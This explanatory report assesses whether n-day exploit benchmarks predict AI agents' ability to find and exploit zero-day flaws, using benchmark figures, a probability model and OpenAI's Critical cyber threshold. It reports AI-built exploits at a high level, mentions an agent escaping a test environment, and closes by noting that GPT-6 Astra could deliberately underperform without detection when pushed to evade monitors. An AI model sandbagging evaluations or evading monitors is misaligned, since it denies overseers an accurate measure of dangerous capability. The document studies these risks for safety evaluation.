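A stolen exploit or an agent that escapes the test environment would do the most damage just after the patch appears, when few people have installed it. A team that isn't confident in its security should therefore also wait before running the test, even though the flaw will be less recent.

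## What success on patched bugs says about unknown ones

An agent in an n-day test starts with a patch, which reveals that a flaw exists, where it is and what caused it, whereas someone looking for a zero-day starts with a program that may not contain a usable flaw. An agent that passes the test may therefore have shown only that it can build an exploit for a flaw it has been given, and not that it could have found the flaw itself.

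A failure seems more conclusive, but only about the flaw tested. If an agent can't exploit a flaw with the patch in front of it, it would hardly do better without the patch. In an n-day test, though, the tester picks the flaw, and it may be impossible to exploit. An attacker looking for zero-days can search a whole program, or hundreds, and stop at the first flaw that works.

### How much work the patch saves

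Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine over the network. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all the runs together cost just under $20,000. With a patch, an attacker could have skipped nearly all of that search. The $20,000 figure somewhat overstates the saving, because the other runs produced several dozen more findings.

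Knowing that a flaw exists also helps, because the agent has a reason to keep trying after each failure. Without a patch, it has to decide when to give up on code that may have no flaw.

Agents do worse on the same flaws when they get less help. GPT-4.1 reproduced far fewer of CyberGym's flaws without descriptions. Memory probably doesn't explain the ones it did reproduce, since Wang and colleagues report that it triggered five of the 142 flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff, about the same rate as for the whole set. CyberGym only measures crashes. CyberBinGym compared exploits with and without the patched program, but the comparison was too small to show how much a patch helps.

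Finding a flaw isn't necessarily harder than exploiting it, though. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced early access to Mythos Preview for defenders, reports that the model found thousands of zero-days within weeks, nearly all without human steering. Outsiders can't check most of this, because developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at the time. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model.

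Opus 4.6, the weaker model, was already good at finding flaws. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the model had found, and all of them were real. But Opus 4.6 could hardly ever turn the Firefox flaws it found into exploits.

Scores for two of OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. OpenAI reports 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench Pro, which tests the ability to find flaws in script engines. On the recent Chrome flaws, where the models had the patch and had to build an exploit, Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol, even in the runs where Sol hit fewer limits. SEC-bench Pro uses known flaws, so the models may have remembered some of them, which could have raised both scores and narrowed the gap.

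Exploit building seems to be the bottleneck for these models, and n-day tests measure it. That supports the narrower claim the proxy argument depends on, that the hard part is the work n-day and zero-day attacks share. The claim is weaker for software that people have searched so thoroughly that few flaws are left.

### Why failure with a patch proves little

Some assigned flaws, including many in ExploitGym, may be useless to an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that agents did better on V8 flaws reported by people than on those found by an automated tool. They think this is because people tend to report more serious flaws, while the tool often finds shallow crashes. An agent's score therefore depends partly on where the testers got the flaws.

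Carlini and colleagues' exercise with 100 Linux kernel flaws shows how much choosing targets can raise a success rate. Mythos Preview picked 40 of them and exploited more than half of those. If it had also attempted the 60 it rejected and failed every time, its success rate would have been a little over 20% instead of over 50%, with no change in its ability. A zero-day attacker can also drop unpromising flaws and look for better ones.

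An attacker can also look for places where defences are missing. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files, then built an exploit that lets someone on the internet take full control of the machine without an account. No human helped after the first request. The exploit was fairly simple because the mitigations that would normally stop this kind of attack didn't cover that code.

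An outside security company also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, with human guidance. The same model had failed in nearly all its attempts on Firefox. Anyone judging it by Firefox alone would have underestimated what it could do against an easier target.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a large program contains 200 flaws that nobody knows about. An agent has a 2% chance of finding each flaw and a 40% chance of exploiting each one it finds.

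The agent both finds and exploits a particular flaw with probability 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. It fails on all 200 with probability (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰, which is about 0.20. So it gets at least one working exploit with probability of about 0.80, even though it misses 98% of the flaws and can't exploit most of those it finds. With N flaws, a finding probability f and an exploit probability e, the general formula is:

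P(at least one exploit) = 1 − (1 − f × e)ᴺ

| Case | Flaws (N) | Chance of finding each (f) | Chance of exploiting a found flaw (e) | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 200 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Half as many flaws | 100 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Half as good at finding | 200 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Half as good at exploiting | 200 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Twice as good at finding | 200 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
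| Poor at exploiting | 200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Poor at exploiting, ten times as many flaws | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Halving any of the three numbers has almost the same effect, because the result depends on their product when the chances are small. In the starting example, the product is 1.6, which is also the number of exploits the agent would produce on average.

The last two rows matter most for interpreting a low n-day score. An agent that exploits only 1 in 20 known flaws is probably harmless against one program, but if it can search ten times as much software, it will probably get an exploit somewhere.

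#### If the flaws aren't independent

The formula assumes that success on one flaw is independent of success on another. This is often false, because a single mitigation can make every flaw in a program harder to exploit.

In an extreme case, the agent has a 40% chance of being able to defeat the program's defences, which would let it exploit every flaw it finds. Otherwise it exploits none. It still produces 1.6 exploits on average. Its chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.98, so its chance of producing at least one exploit is 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.39. This is about half the original figure. More searching hardly helps this agent, because it already finds a flaw almost every time.

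Mythos Preview's attempts to attack Linux from another computer resemble this case, because the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of the flaws it found. A search across many different programs is closer to the independent case, because their defences differ.

#### The n-day score may be the wrong number to use

The flaws an agent finds for itself may be harder to exploit than the ones in an n-day test, so a value of e taken from the test may not apply to them. Anthropic has some evidence on this from a test it runs regularly, in which its models get one run at each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It grades the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash up to full control over what the program does next.

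Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, tested on fully patched programs, produced 595 crashes at the lowest two levels, a handful at the next two, and ten at the highest, which is full control. Those ten were fewer than 2% of its crashes. In the later test on recent Firefox patches, the same model turned eight of its 14 proofs of concept (57%) into exploits.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Firefox test gave the model three attempts at each exploit and used flaws that Mozilla had already classed as security problems, while many crashes in ordinary software are no use to an attacker. These differences are also why an n-day score can be much too high to use as e. Even at a success rate of about one in 700, though, the model took control of ten programs.

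### Exploits of flaws that nobody assigned

Some agents in n-day tests have exploited a flaw other than the one they were assigned. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets, 69 of them (31%) through a different flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, 90 of them (43%) through a different flaw. All seven models in the test captured 575 in total, including 206 (36%) through a different flaw.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the leading agents can find and exploit flaws they didn't already know about. It is some evidence, but these discoveries were easier than finding a zero-day. The programs were old versions, and as the team acknowledges, the agents may already have known about other flaws in them. The agents also had a PoC and a description that led them to a weak part of the code, and they often found a better flaw nearby. The team had also switched off the main defences. The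 few runs in which an agent gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program afresh came closest to a real zero-day attack.

An attacker wouldn't care which flaw an exploit used. The two leading models were nearly tied on captured secrets, and Mythos Preview was well ahead only on exploits of the assigned flaw. Counting only those exploits is right for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, which is one of the benchmark's purposes. To predict zero-day ability, it is probably better to count all captured secrets, as long as reviewers remove exploits the agent merely remembered.

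CyberGym's agents accidentally found flaws that were certainly new. Their task was to trigger known flaws, but 759 of their PoCs also crashed the versions in which developers had fixed those flaws. Wang and colleagues ran those PoCs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine zero-days, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. In 18 other cases, the PoC showed that the original fix was incomplete.

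The models that did this were much weaker than today's, and the best of them reproduced about a fifth of the known flaws. Nobody had reported the nine new flaws, so the agents can't have remembered a write-up of them. But the team didn't test whether any of the nine crashes could be turned into an exploit that gives an attacker control.

### Do the two abilities improve together?

CyberGym then tested whether two models could find unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 found seven zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known flaws, and the paper concluded that its benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability.

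One pair of models is weak support for that. Two other pairs have results of both kinds:

| Models compared | Known flaws | Unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | About 9% and 22% reproduced | 7 and 22 zero-days found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 2 and 181 working Firefox exploits | Full control of 0 and 10 open-source programs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 30.3% and 42.4% on ExploitGym | 1 and 10 of 22 challenges on Sandbox Bench |

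Anthropic published the Firefox figures in April 2026 in a post that was mostly about zero-days, but the flaws in this test were n-days. Opus 4.6 had found them in Firefox 147, and Mozilla had fixed them in Firefox 148 before the test, so the models only had to turn known flaws into exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts and got partway to control in 29 more. The result shows a huge improvement in exploit building, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview had 181 ways to break into Firefox, because the figure counts attempts rather than separate flaws and the target lacked the browser's process sandbox.

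Carlini and colleagues had doubts about tests on known flaws. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of their benchmarks, and when they asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore focused on zero-days, because the model can't have seen a write-up of them.

Sandbox Bench is an internal OpenAI test with 22 targets that resemble software the company uses internally: five runtimes (software that runs other programs' code), 14 programs that read complex file formats, and three proxies that control outgoing network traffic. The agent gets the source code and has to capture a secret. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. OpenAI reports that Astra broke four runtimes, five file readers and one proxy, while Sol broke a single runtime. These results include the failed attempts, which most demonstrations with zero-days leave out.

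In all three pairs, the model that did better on known flaws also did better on unknown ones. This supports the proxy argument somewhat, but the better model in each pair was also the newer one. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a hard mathematics test might have ranked them in the same order.

The sizes of the gaps don't match either. Astra's score was 1.4 times Sol's on ExploitGym and ten times Sol's on Sandbox Bench. The second ratio is imprecise because Sol succeeded only once, but nobody could have predicted such a large gap from the ExploitGym scores. N-day results seem fairly useful for predicting which model is more dangerous, but poor for estimating how large the difference is.

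Comparing models that are equally good at either finding flaws or exploiting them would better test whether the two abilities go together. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost level at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them. So models with similar skill at finding flaws can differ widely in exploiting them, and an n-day exploit test would have missed how good Opus 5 was at discovery.

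### The "Critical" threshold

These inferences matter because AI companies use test results to decide which precautions a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

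A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

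#### What supported the rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined n-day scores with evidence on zero-days. The n-day scores are good evidence that Astra can build exploits, but neither condition in the definition is about known flaws.

The supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system are much closer to the first condition, because Astra found the flaws itself. But the condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Sandbox Bench adds ten targets, but these may not count as hardened critical systems, because OpenAI says its own security doesn't depend on that software alone.

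Outside testing adds some variety to the targets. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited a flaw in a widely used database system, including its latest release, that let an attacker run commands on the server. Astra also attacked a common browser's script engine with the browser's sandbox switched off, and found a way for a phone app to alter text messages that it only had permission to read. None of these targets was fully hardened, so the results are better evidence that Astra can exploit zero-days in many real systems than that those systems were hardened.

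#### What the British test adds for both Astra models

The December report from the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), bears mainly on the second condition, because the models had to plan and carry out a whole attack. They attacked a simulated company network whose design, according to AISI, had gone through a security review. AISI published its results after OpenAI had rated both models Critical, so the test is outside evidence for those ratings but was not their original basis.

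Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The main reservations it lists are that nobody was defending the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

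The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. This doesn't show how it would do on other networks, because all 12 runs may have succeeded by exploiting the same weakness. Repeated runs against one target measure reliability, but OpenAI's definition also refers to "targets" in the plural.

#### What an n-day score could add or replace

N-day tests could provide broader evidence than zero-day tests have so far. Experts can supervise only a few long zero-day attacks, and each success reveals a flaw that they have to report. With n-day tasks, a tester can run hundreds, count the failures and let others repeat the work. To provide evidence about "many hardened systems", the tasks would have to cover many products with their defences on. ExploitBench has the defences on but covers only V8, while ExploitGym covers far more software but leaves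 the main defences off by default.

Such a test could replace zero-day attacks as a measure of exploit building, but not of discovery. For that, the company would need a separate test in which the model searches current software for flaws. Multiplying the discovery rate by the exploit rate, as in the worked example, would give a rough estimate of zero-day ability. The estimate would be better if testers measured the exploit rate on flaws the model had found itself.

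A low n-day score might be more useful than a high one, because it could help rule out a Critical rating early and with little effort. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws with the defences off and none with them on. This low score matched its zero-day results in Anthropic's open-source test, where it never gained full control of a program.

But the score has to be very low. In the worked example, the agent finds four of the 200 flaws on average. Its chance of building at least one exploit stays below 5% only if its exploit rate is under about 1.3%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 230 flaws known to be exploitable, and the agent would have to fail on every one.

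A set of roughly that size already exists, because agents have exploited 239 of ExploitGym's flaws. Most of those exploits worked only with the defences off, but testing with them off is a conservative way to rule out an ability, because the agent's task is easier than a real attacker's. Contamination also matters less here, because remembering an old flaw would usually raise the score. The greater danger is that a model deliberately does badly on the test. The OpenAI system card reports that Astra could do this without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.
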